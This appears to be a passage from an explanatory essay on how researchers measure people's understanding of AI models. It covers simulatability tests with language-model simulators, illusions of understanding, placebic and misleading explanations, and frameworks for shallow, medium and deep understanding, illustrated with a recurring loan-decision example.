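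Other researchers train a simulator instead of prompting a language model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a simulator with the same architecture as the model it has to predict. The score for a kind of explanation is the improvement it brings:

score = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

Subtracting the simulator's accuracy without explanations removes credit for what it could have predicted anyway. But this simulator also receives explanations for the test cases, which risks the same kind of leak as Ana's letter. A network that shares the model's architecture may also be able to use explanations that would mean nothing to a person.

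Language models pose a different problem because they can often do the task without an explanation. Suppose a researcher gives Ana's letter to a language model and asks whether the lender approved Ben. The language model might answer yes because Ben, with modest debts and a steady job, seems like a reasonable risk. The answer would be correct, but the letter would not have contributed to it.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found evidence that this happens. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that assigns professions to biographies. Half the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70% when given only the task description and category names, with no examples or explanations.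 To score that high, they must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The simulators apparently tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier, so even correct predictions of its errors didn't show that they had learned anything about it.

Adding explanations usually raised the scores only slightly. For the category "dentist", one method listed words such as "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against the category, while another listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry" as evidence for it. Both methods received the same average score, 71.2%, on the set of professions that included dentists. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its scores.

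Hiding the names of the categories, by calling them "Class 0", "Class 1" and so on, is meant to make the simulator learn from the examples and explanations, but Poché and colleagues showed that it creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation that gave only the name of the predicted category, for instance by associating Class 0 with "surgeon". It contained nothing about how the classifier worked, but it scored highest of all because the simulator could learn from it what the hidden labels meant.

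These experiments used language models with at most 15 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but their greater knowledge of most tasks also makes it easier for them to ignore the explanations. Three of the four simulators showed small gains from explanations, while the fourth showed the reverse.

Human participants can take the same shortcut, so Baer and colleagues used meaningless wavy lines instead of photographs. Language models have prior knowledge about far more subjects than any one person does, which makes it harder to find a task on which they have to rely on the explanation. Poché and colleagues recommend unfamiliar or difficult tasks, several different simulators, and a deliberately useless explanation as a check. They found the clearest benefits from explanations on a dataset of easily confused emotions,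 such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse on their own.

A more direct test is to give people and language models the same explanations and compare the results. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) does this to test whether a model's explanations of its own answers make the model easier to predict. Matching average scores would not be enough to justify replacing the people, because a simulator could reach the right average while ignoring every explanation. The lender could check for this by swapping Ana's letter for one with false information. If the simulator's predictions stayed the same, the lender could not use its score to judge whether the real letter helps applicants.

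## Feeling that one understands a model without understanding it

Asking people whether they understand a model is much easier than testing whether they can predict what it will do, and many studies of explainable AI only ask. Participants read an explanation and rate their understanding on a five- or seven-point scale. These ratings measure perceived understanding. Demonstrated understanding is what people show when they use the explanation for a task, such as predicting the model's output for a new case. Ana might well have given her letter full marks for clarity and still been wrong about Ben.

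### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they understand everyday devices better than they do, and tend to find this out only when they try to explain one. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. People learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
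2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding lower after writing their explanations. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta), so it isn't just general overconfidence. Warning people about the test made the drop smaller but didn't remove it, according to a passage from the original paper quoted on the blog Skeptophilia. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 people in total.

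The drop in ratings is harder to interpret than it looks. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), people rated how well they understood six devices, explained one, and then rated all six again. In the first experiment, with 240 people, the average rating of the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60, but ratings of the other five fell too. A second experiment, with 327 people, added a group who copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device.

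| What people did between the two ratings | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the device they were rating | 3.47 | 3.11 |
| Explained a different device | 3.47 | 3.03 |
| Copied out a description of a bedroom | 3.56 | 3.37 |

About half of the drop therefore seems to come from giving a second rating. Much of the rest looks like a general loss of confidence, since people who struggled to explain a zipper also lowered their ratings for helicopters. A lower second rating shows only that people no longer stand by their first one. To find out how much they knew, or which part of the mechanism they were missing, researchers have to compare ratings with performance.

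Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes. People who can name a device's parts may take this for knowing how the parts work together. They also get little practice at giving explanations, and it is hard to tell when an explanation of a mechanism is complete. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. For example, someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants to know how to connect them, not how radio waves work. An explanation that lists a model's features and their scores could easily lead people to mistake knowing the parts for knowing how they work together, because it doesn't show how the model combines them.

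### Overrating one's understanding of a loan model

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who received explanations of a model. Participants played private lenders on an online platform. A random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined, predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts. A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests at a time, with a cell shaded red if, according to the attribution method SHAP, that fact raised the predicted risk, and blue if it lowered it. Participants could load more requests and test invented ones.

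On the researchers' seven-point scale, a rating of 1 meant being able to name the features the model used, 4 meant knowing their relative importance, and 7 meant knowing how much each value counted and how features interacted. Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online by themselves.

| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
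| After seeing predictions without explanations | (no rating) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output in a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, people chose which of five ranges the predicted risk fell into, and in two they picked the riskiest or safest of three requests. Guessing would get about 1.9 right on average. People with a moderator averaged 2.85 and people online 2.66, so both groups beat chance by about one question. Yet before the test, the online group had rated their understanding well above the level that stood for knowing which features matter most.

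Writing an explanation made people more modest about their understanding only when they put effort into it. Participants with a moderator spent 9.8 minutes exploring the spreadsheet, compared with 3.8 minutes for those online, and 48% of them lowered their rating of their own understanding after writing. Online, 25% did, and the average rating hardly changed until people saw their results. The online group was also more confident about its individual predictions, although its errors were larger.

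Six participants thought aloud as they worked, which showed how some of the mistakes arose. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that gender also mattered. All six realised that features interacted but often misjudged how much. A reader could make the same mistake about Ana's lender if a chart shaded "one year in the job" dark red for Ana. They might conclude that a short time in a job always counts against an applicant, although it makes no difference to someone with a score of 50.

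The study shows that people were overconfident more clearly than it shows why. The online group already rated itself at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, and the explanations added only 0.42. Everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so the results don't show whether explanations improved people's predictions. Some of the final drop in ratings may also reflect disappointment. A person could know that credit history matters most, which is enough for a 4, and still put most of the risks in the wrong range.

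Chatbots may also make people feel that they understand a subject better than they do. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on 102 university students, reports that explanations from AI chatbots increase this illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* discusses one possible reason, which is that people believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

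### Empty explanations that satisfy people

Suppose Ana's letter had read: "Our model considered your income, debt and employment history and found that you did not meet our criteria." This looks like an explanation, but Ana already knew that the lender had refused her and what she had written on her application. Researchers call such explanations placebic. The idea goes back to experiments by Ellen Langer and colleagues in 1978, in which people accepted uninformative excuses if the inconvenience to them was small.

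Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared placebic explanations with useful ones. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for hypothetical people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each. One group of 63 received no explanations. Another received placebic ones, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". The third received explanations the researchers call actionable, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. All three groups then did ten more scenarios without explanations.

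In the test, people who had received actionable explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for placebic explanations and 2.87 for none. The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.0025). The placebic group did no better than the group without explanations.

Satisfaction with the AI agent was practically the same for both kinds of explanation. The researchers tested whether the two averages lay within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, and they did, though the result only just reached significance (p = 0.048). A lender relying on this survey would have no reason to choose an informative letter over an empty one.

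People may have noticed some difference, however. When they rated how much the explanations had helped them understand, actionable explanations scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than empty ones. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but the ratings weren't statistically equivalent either. All three groups also rated their satisfaction with the practice section, and the ratings of the group given empty explanations didn't differ significantly from those of the group given none. The experiment therefore supports the claim that satisfaction is a poor measure of an explanation more strongly than the claim that empty explanations please people.

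Earlier results on placebic explanations are mixed. According to Shymanski and colleagues, Malin Eiband and colleagues found in 2019 that placebic explanations raised people's trust in a system that recommends healthy choices as much as real ones did. In the same year, Mahsan Nourani and colleagues found that people responded differently to meaningful and meaningless heatmaps on images. A likely reason is that anyone can see when a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a picture, but someone who knows little about pensions can't easily tell what an explanation of them has left out.

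### Reading too much into a correct explanation

Ana's actual letter does give her some information, but because it mentions only income, she might infer that income was the most important factor in the refusal. The letter doesn't support that conclusion, since it gives only one change that would have reversed the decision, and a year longer in her job would have reversed it too.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of mistake in an online study of 200 people. The study used four types of explanation: a description of the model's structure, a picture of its decision boundary, a counterfactual, and a chart of feature importance. The models were simple enough to read directly, so the researchers could be sure the explanations were accurate. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about information it contained and one about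 information it didn't, and rated their confidence in each judgement.

People found it easier to recognise what an explanation contained than what it left open. Feature-importance charts and decision-boundary pictures were the easiest to understand, but people also over-interpreted them most often. Counterfactuals and descriptions of the model's structure were harder to follow but misled fewer people. Making an explanation easier to read may therefore make people less careful about its limits. However, the four types also leave out different things, which could explain some of the pattern.

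People who correctly identified the information in an explanation were more confident than those who didn't. But people who recognised that an explanation left something open were less confident than those who wrongly read an answer into it.

Attributions can make people feel that they understand a model when they don't. Compared with the average applicant, Ana loses 5 points for her income and 4 for her debt. Both numbers are negative, but she would have to raise her income and lower her debt to improve her score. An attribution doesn't show which way to move a feature. Ana can fill this in because she already knows that lenders prefer high incomes and low debts. With a less familiar feature, such as the number of credit accounts, she would have to guess, and might not notice that she was guessing.

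In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people to find out how they reasoned from explanations of a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally interpreted the information in the explanations correctly. But when a question went beyond what an explanation showed, they often made up a plausible assumption about how the explanation worked and inferred an answer from it. For example, one kind of explanation was a curve showing how an applicant's score would change with one feature, and some participants took it as evidence of how important that feature was. The researchers call such explanations "leaky" because they hide technical details that people need to interpret them correctly.

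In the interviews, giving people more explanations didn't reliably correct their misreadings. The researchers tried both a dashboard of several explanations and a chatbot that chose a suitable one for each question. People who already think they have an answer may have no reason to revise it when they see another chart. The researchers then built a chatbot that first says why the current explanation can't answer the question, then provides one that can. In an online study of 316 people, this made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions, both for feature importance charts and for curves. For Ana, the equivalent would be a line in her letter saying that other changes could also have got her the loan and that the letter doesn't rank them.

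### Fluent text, confidence and false trust

Language models can now write readable explanations of almost any subject. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) used one to describe charts from SHAP, LIME and other explanation methods in plain language. They showed 128 people charts from seven scenarios with and without the text. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points, both on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. A statistical analysis suggested that the text increased trust partly by making people feel they understood.

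The study didn't test people's understanding, so the ratings would look the same whether the text helped people understand the models or only made them feel that they did. The large gain among beginners fits both possibilities, because beginners had the most to learn but were also the least able to notice a mistake in the text.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) also measured performance. The researchers showed each participant eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. A language model had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. The participants had finished high school and knew enough to follow an explanation, but the researchers chose problems whose answers few of them could check. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a bonus for each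 correct judgement.

The participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the model's answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, and arguments both for and against it. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The table's figures for wrong answers accepted are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

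| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

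Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures support a weaker claim. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and 2 points more of the wrong ones. For one-sided arguments, the increases were 14 and 5 points. Most of the extra acceptance was therefore of right answers, and by the researchers' own definition, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The differences are also uncertain, because each group made about 200 judgements. The largest difference in accuracy between two groups is 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 5.

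Presenting both sides looks promising, since it was the only condition in which people accepted clearly fewer wrong answers than when they saw the answer alone. But they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Anyone who reads a convincing solution to a problem they can't solve themselves is in a similar position.

Other studies that Palod and colleagues cite better support the worry about fluent text. Kim and colleagues found that language models' explanations made people rely more on the models' answers, whether correct or incorrect. Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw a single response trusted it equally whether or not its explanation was faithful. But people don't accept everything a chatbot writes. In an experiment described in In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, explanations generally made people give a chatbot's advice more weight, but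 people gave the advice less weight when the explanation indicated that it might be poor.

People can also underrate how helpful an explanation is. In the study of exam problems, people rated the model's reasoning and summaries of it as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, but those who saw the full reasoning judged the answers as accurately as any group.

### When people's ratings of their own understanding are informative

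One could defend the feeling of understanding as a guide to inquiry. Nobody has time to test everything they think they know. Confusion prompts people to ask questions, and a feeling of understanding lets them stop. Their understanding may be shallow but still good enough. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, points out that laypeople's explanations are coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists' explanations may be similar, yet science works because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand.

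This defence works better for confusion than for the feeling of understanding. If Ana is puzzled by her letter, she can ask the lender a question and learn something from the reply, but if the letter seems perfectly clear, she won't ask, and nothing in it would lead her to wonder about a two-year rule. The feeling is also biased toward simplistic explanations, which, according to *The Flatland Fallacy*, give people the sense that they understand complex things. Someone who stops inquiring when things feel clear will tend to stop earliest where an explanation has simplified the most. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding. Anyone who thinks that understanding is an ability can easily accept this. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists treat every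 explanation as provisional and use methods that can expose its failures.

Inaccurate self-ratings can still be useful for comparing people. If everyone overrates their understanding by two points, the people with the highest ratings still understand the most. Whether ratings rank people correctly seems to depend on when researchers ask for them and what they ask about.

People judge their own knowledge more accurately after trying to use it. *How causal information affects decisions* reports an experiment in which people answered a question about diabetes and then said how confident they were. Those who were very confident had almost six times the odds of being right as those who were somewhat confident. On a question about body weight, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

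Trying to answer questions about a model doesn't always show people that they understand it less than they thought. The online participants in the study by Chromik and colleagues kept their high ratings through all eight test questions and lowered them only when they saw the answers. Feedback may also explain why some ratings in the pension experiment were related to performance. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section (correlation with error −0.39) and thought the explanations had helped them more (−0.32). They gave these ratings after seeing their error on every test question, so they knew roughly how well they had done. Their satisfaction with the agent had almost no relation to their errors (−0.07).

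In Baer and colleagues' experiment with wavy lines, people's ratings tracked their performance only when the heatmaps used as explanations were fully correct. This limits the use of ratings for detecting faulty explanations.

Ratings are enough for measuring the feeling itself, for example whether applicants find a letter readable or would complain about it. A lender that wants to know whether Ana understands its rule could ask her to predict Ben's result, tell her the actual result, and then ask her to rate her understanding.

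## Descriptions of shallow, medium and deep comprehension

When the lender asks Ana about Ben, it learns whether she can predict one verdict. It may also want to compare her understanding of its rule with that of other people, such as Ben or its own analyst. Researchers often call understanding shallow or deep, but they mean different things by depth: how connected a person's knowledge is, what the person can do, or which questions the person can answer.

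### Knowing that and knowing how

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of understanding that an explanation can produce. *Comprehension*, in the paper's narrow sense, is knowing that something is so. *Enabledness* is knowing how to do or decide something, and people can have it without being able to put it into words. Each ranges from shallow to deep. Shallow comprehension consists of a few loosely connected ideas, and deep comprehension of many closely connected ones. Someone with shallow enabledness can follow a recipe in familiar circumstances, while someone with deep enabledness can adapt to unfamiliar ones.

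Their main example is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles". In outline, it looks like this:

```
counter = 99
while counter is above 0:
    print a verse about that many bottles
    subtract 1 from counter
    print how many bottles are left
```

The word "while" starts a loop, so the computer repeats the indented lines for as long as the counter is above 0.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
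| Comprehension | The program prints the song, and the indented lines repeat while the counter is above 0. | Each repetition lowers the counter, and this eventually stops the loop. The program will wrongly print "1 bottles". A similar loop could keep retrying a download until it is complete. |
| Enabledness | The person can make the song start at 77 bottles, or subtract 2 each time. | The person can correct "1 bottles" by rearranging lines and combining several loops. |

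If someone changes the program to subtract 2 each time, the song will end with −1 bottles, because the counter goes from 1 to −1 before the computer checks it again. A person with only shallow enabledness can make this change, but predicting the result takes deep comprehension of how the lines inside the loop affect its condition.

Comprehension and enabledness can each be shallow or deep, so there are four combinations. A novice who can make a loop run exactly three times, but can't write a more flexible condition, has little of either. A self-taught programmer may have deep enabledness and shallow comprehension, getting the conditions right from long practice without training in logic. Another programmer may fully understand when the loop stops but be unable to write it in a different form. A programmer who can choose a condition for a new problem, write it correctly and explain why it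 works has both deep comprehension and deep enabledness, which Buschmeier and colleagues see as the basis of *agency*, the ability to control and adapt one's surroundings.

Buschmeier and colleagues argue that the two kinds usually grow together, so people rarely have a lot of one and almost none of the other. They give an apparent counterexample themselves: most native speakers of English can choose correctly between "I read" and "I am reading" but can't explain the choice. However, native speakers don't learn this from explanations, and the claim is mainly about skills that people do learn that way. Teachers call the opposite mismatch inert knowledge. For example, someone may know all about spinning wheels and fibres but be unable to spin yarn. Ana could likewise know about the two-year rule and still change jobs without thinking of it.

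Buschmeier and colleagues also apply their model to a bank's website that decides on loans and offers counterfactual explanations. They imagine a client who can read such explanations but doesn't know how banks make decisions. At first, the client's comprehension and enabledness are both shallow. The website asks for income, credit score and details of the loan, so the client gathers that these probably matter. After a refusal, the client asks what different answers would have led to, and learns that several small changes may work better than one large one. This deepens the client's comprehension. With more experimenting, the client also gets better at predicting the bank's decisions, which Buschmeier and colleagues count as enabledness.

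They don't say how many correct predictions would make the client's enabledness deep. They think deep understanding has no fixed definition, because depth depends on the subject, the explanation and the person's goal. This is reasonable for a teacher working with one student, but without a fixed definition, researchers in two studies could both report deep understanding and mean different things by it.

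If prediction belongs to enabledness, forward simulation tests enabledness but not comprehension. The experiment with wavy lines fits this idea, since many of the people who predicted best did not describe the AI's rule. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of understanding directly. Trained explainers taught 104 students the board game Quarto! without the game in front of them. Some explainers concentrated on the pieces and rules, some on strategy and what makes the game distinctive, and others connected the two. Students who heard the connected explanation scored higher on enabledness than the other students combined (p = 0.030), but not on comprehension. The effect was small, with the type of explanation accounting for about 4.5% of the variation in enabledness. Terfloth and colleagues had also expected the explanation of the rules to favour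 comprehension and the explanation of strategy to favour enabledness, but these two groups did equally well.

### Bloom's taxonomy

Buschmeier and colleagues take part of their idea of depth from education. In 1956 Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published a taxonomy of what teachers want students to be able to do with their knowledge. A later revision by Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl has six levels, from simple to complex, one of which is called "understanding".

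| Level | A task about the lender's rule |
|---|---|
| Remembering | Recall the income that Ana's letter mentions. |
| Understanding | Put the letter into your own words. |
| Applying | Work out Ben's verdict from the printed rule. |
| Analysing | Separate the effect of income and debt from the effect of job length. |
| Evaluating | Judge whether two years in a job is a reasonable requirement. |
| Creating | Write a new rule that lowers the bar gradually as people stay in their jobs. |

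Buschmeier and colleagues class remembering and understanding as shallow comprehension, and analysing, evaluating and creating as deep. They place applying between the two, because people have to use what they know in a situation that doesn't prompt them to use it. *Towards Human Cognition Level-based Experiment Design for Counterfactual Explanations (XAI)* (Suffian, Khan and Bogliolo, 2022) proposes testing people who receive counterfactual explanations at each of Bloom's levels, and using their feedback to improve how a system generates the explanations.

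Tasks at the same level can differ in difficulty. As Buschmeier and colleagues point out, a person can create a new sentence or a new scientific article. Some tasks at the upper levels also require no knowledge of the model. Someone who has never seen the lender's rule could write a different one, or object to any rule that penalises people for changing jobs. To measure understanding of a model with these levels, a researcher therefore has to choose tasks that people can't do without knowing how that model behaves.

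### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks questions about causes by the information a person needs to answer them. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sets out the three rungs of this ladder and their notation:

- *Association* is about what one observation tells us about another, such as what a symptom tells us about a disease. P(y | x) is the probability of y in cases where we see x.
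- *Intervention* is about the effect of doing something, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone brings x about.
- *Counterfactuals* are about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone anyway. P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

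In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to research on machine-learning models. They warn that evidence from one rung doesn't justify claims on a higher one.

For example, suppose that 600 of the lender's 1,000 applicants own their homes and 400 rent, and that the lender approved 430 of the owners (72%) and 220 of the renters (55%). Home ownership is then associated with getting a loan, but only because owners have usually been in their jobs longer. The lender's rule doesn't use home ownership, so if everyone bought a home and nothing else changed, the lender would still approve 65% of applicants. Someone who knew only the association might mistakenly advise Ana to buy a home to improve her chances of getting a loan.

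Knowing the effect of an intervention can still leave a counterfactual question open. Of the 200 applicants with less than two years in their jobs, the lender approved 50, or 25%. If it treated all 200 as having two years, it would approve 150, or 75%. Under the actual rule, the original 50 would keep their loans, and 100 of the 150 people it refused would gain one. A very strange rule could produce the same percentages by approving all 150 people the lender had refused and refusing the 50 it had approved. Someone who knew only the two percentages couldn't tell which rule the lender used, so they couldn't tell whether Ana would have gained a loan.

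According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), people can answer a question on one rung of the hierarchy only if they have information from that rung or a higher one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports that Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all causal models, observations alone are not enough to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

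However, the ladder ranks questions rather than the people who answer them. Nobody can both take and not take an aspirin for the same headache, but the lender can enter Ana's application again with one number changed. Ana could do the same on the web page that returns a verdict for any application, and so answer questions on the top rung without understanding the rule.

### Six abilities in a pyramid

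*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) combines ideas from Bloom, Pearl and several other sources into a scheme for AI systems. It describes understanding through abilities because researchers can test what people do more easily than what goes on in their heads. It arranges six abilities in a pyramid, with the least demanding at the bottom, and illustrates them with a system that ranks job applicants. The same abilities apply to the lender.

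| Ability, from the bottom up | What it involves | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Knowing what a piece of information stands for | Ana sees that the letter is a refusal. |
| Assessing | Judging when an output, or something else about the system, is inadequate | A loan officer suspects that a refusal was a mistake. |
| Predicting | Anticipating what the system will do | A customer expects the lender to approve Ben. |
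| Intervening (same level as explaining) | Acting on the system to reach a goal | Ana stays in her job for another year and applies again. |
| Explaining (same level as intervening) | Giving the causes of an output, or describing how the system's parts work together | The analyst says which of the two bars Ana failed to reach. |
| Designing | Specifying the parts of a system and how they fit together, so that it meets set requirements | A developer writes a readable rule that keeps defaults below a chosen limit. |

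To predict, a person works out the verdict from an application, whereas to intervene, they start with the verdict they want and work out what to change. Speith and colleagues connect predicting with Pearl's rung of association, because someone can learn to predict a system's outputs by watching it, without knowing what causes them. Intervening usually requires knowing which changes would affect the output. A person can intervene by changing an application, as Ana might, or by changing the system itself, which usually only developers can do.

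Intervening and explaining are at the same level because each requires an ability the other doesn't. A person who can explain a system in words may lack the technical skill to change it, and a person who can intervene may be unable to say how they knew what to do. This resembles the distinction between comprehension and enabledness.

Designing is at the top because it requires a complete account of how the system works. Training a deep network doesn't count as designing it, since the people who train it don't specify how it reaches its outputs. Speith and colleagues add that a complete explanation, covering every part and how the parts interact, is practically a design. They know of no experiment that has tested designing, but researchers have tested the abilities in the middle of the pyramid. In one study, people worked out a decision tree's output, checked whether parts of the tree were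 valid, and identified which values to change to alter a classification.

Assessing is near the bottom of this pyramid, although Bloom's closest equivalent, evaluating, is the fifth of six levels. This is partly because assessing includes both easy and hard tasks. Anyone can see that a photo app is wrong when it labels a dog as a teapot, but judging whether a lender treats its applicants fairly can require a detailed study of its decisions. Speith and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of an ability depends on the case and that people may have a higher ability without a lower one, so the pyramid describes only a general tendency.

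### One type of understanding at different levels

For Páez, depth depends partly on how much of a model a person understands. People who study explainable AI often separate post hoc explanations of single decisions from transparency, which makes the workings of a whole model understandable. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that both aim at objectual understanding, but at different levels, and follows Grimm in treating an understanding of one decision as a partial understanding of the model that made it. If this is right, Ana and the lender's analyst need the same type of understanding, but Ana needs to grasp only the parts of the rule that affect her application, while the analyst needs to grasp all of it.

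Páez contrasts mechanistic understanding with functional understanding, which is about what a thing is for and how its outputs relate to its inputs. Someone with a functional understanding of an alarm clock knows that it rings because its owner set it for seven, while someone with a mechanistic understanding knows that a circuit has closed and is powering the buzzer. Páez considers functional understanding a separate and more limited type, and thinks explainable AI should aim for more than that. A person who knows only which inputs have gone with which outputs can't tell whether the pattern will hold for a different kind of data.

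For the same reason, Páez denies that people reason counterfactually when they change a model's inputs and watch what happens. In this view, they are only generalising from a few cases, whereas counterfactual reasoning relies on knowing how the model works. If so, the bank's client in the example by Buschmeier and colleagues would understand less than they suppose.

This seems too strict. In the same paper, Páez says that a person can begin to understand a system by adjusting a lever or an input and observing the effects. Suppose Ana experiments with the lender's web page and finds that 2 thousand of income always makes up for 1 thousand of debt, and that the threshold for approval drops at two years in a job. If she can then work out verdicts before pressing the button, she is reasoning from what she knows about the rule, even though she learned it by experimenting. Páez's warning does apply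 if she has tried only a few cases, because she could easily miss the two-year rule.

### Existing schemes with named levels

*Generalized Constraints as A New Mathematical Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hu and Qu, 2020) describes four levels of comprehension: "unknown", "shallow", "medium shallow" and "deep". Each level belongs to a class of AI methods, and each class is part of the one before it. The classes are AI in general, AI with some added transparency, AI that people can comprehend through ordinary language, and AI that people can comprehend through mathematics.

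One example is Newton's second law. The sentence "The acceleration of an object is proportional to the force imposed" is rated medium shallow, and the formula F = ma is rated deep. The formula contains more information because the sentence leaves out mass. But this ranks ways of expressing knowledge, and a person can recite F = ma without being able to use it. The mathematical form also isn't always more informative. "Income minus twice the debt" means the same as the lender's formula, and a printout of a network's 11 million weights is entirely mathematical but gives Ana no understanding.

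Other three-part schemes divide up something else. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) classifies systems as opaque, interpretable or comprehensible, depending on what they let a user see. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) recounts the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels at which people can understand an information-processing device: roughly, what it computes, by what procedure, and in what physical machinery. Someone could understand one of these very well and the others hardly at all. Research on pilots and other operators uses Mica Endsley's three levels of awareness of one's surroundings, which are perceiving things, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. Unlike the other two schemes, this one ranks what people can do, but its highest level is prediction.

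*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) divides understanding an explanation into three stages: perception, comprehension and interpretation. A person has to see the explanation clearly, take in its content, and then connect it to the model's behaviour. The paper's example of an explanation that supports interpretation is a message that tells a refused loan applicant how far their income fell short and what income would be enough. Ana's letter is very similar, and she could complete all three stages with it and still be wrong about Ben. A person can therefore fully understand an explanation but understand very little of the model.

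### Working definitions of the three levels

None of these schemes divides a person's understanding of a model into shallow, medium and deep. The following working definitions combine elements of several schemes, and other ways of drawing the boundaries would be possible:

- *Shallow*: the person can repeat one explanation of the model.
- *Medium*: the person can predict the model's outputs for new cases within a stated range.
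- *Deep*: the person can say why the model behaves as it does, what would change its behaviour, and where it fails.

Shallow understanding covers remembering and the simpler forms of understanding in Bloom's taxonomy, and recognising in the pyramid. Medium understanding covers applying and predicting. Deep understanding covers analysing, intervening, explaining and the harder kinds of assessing. It doesn't require designing, since an analyst may be able to explain a lending rule but not build a good one.

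| Level and person | A question this person can answer | A question this person can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow: Ana, with only her letter | "What income would have got you the loan?" (64) | "Did Ben get a loan?" |
| Medium: a broker whose clients have all been in their jobs for at least two years | "Will someone with an income of 60, a debt of 19 and six years in the job get a loan?" (Yes: the score is 22.) | "Why did the lender refuse Ana, when clients with lower scores got loans?" |
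| Deep: the lender's analyst, who knows the whole rule but not how anyone trained it | "If the lender lowered the higher bar from 40 to 30, would Ana get a loan?" (No: her score is 26.) | "Which past loans led to a bar of 40 for people new to their jobs?" |

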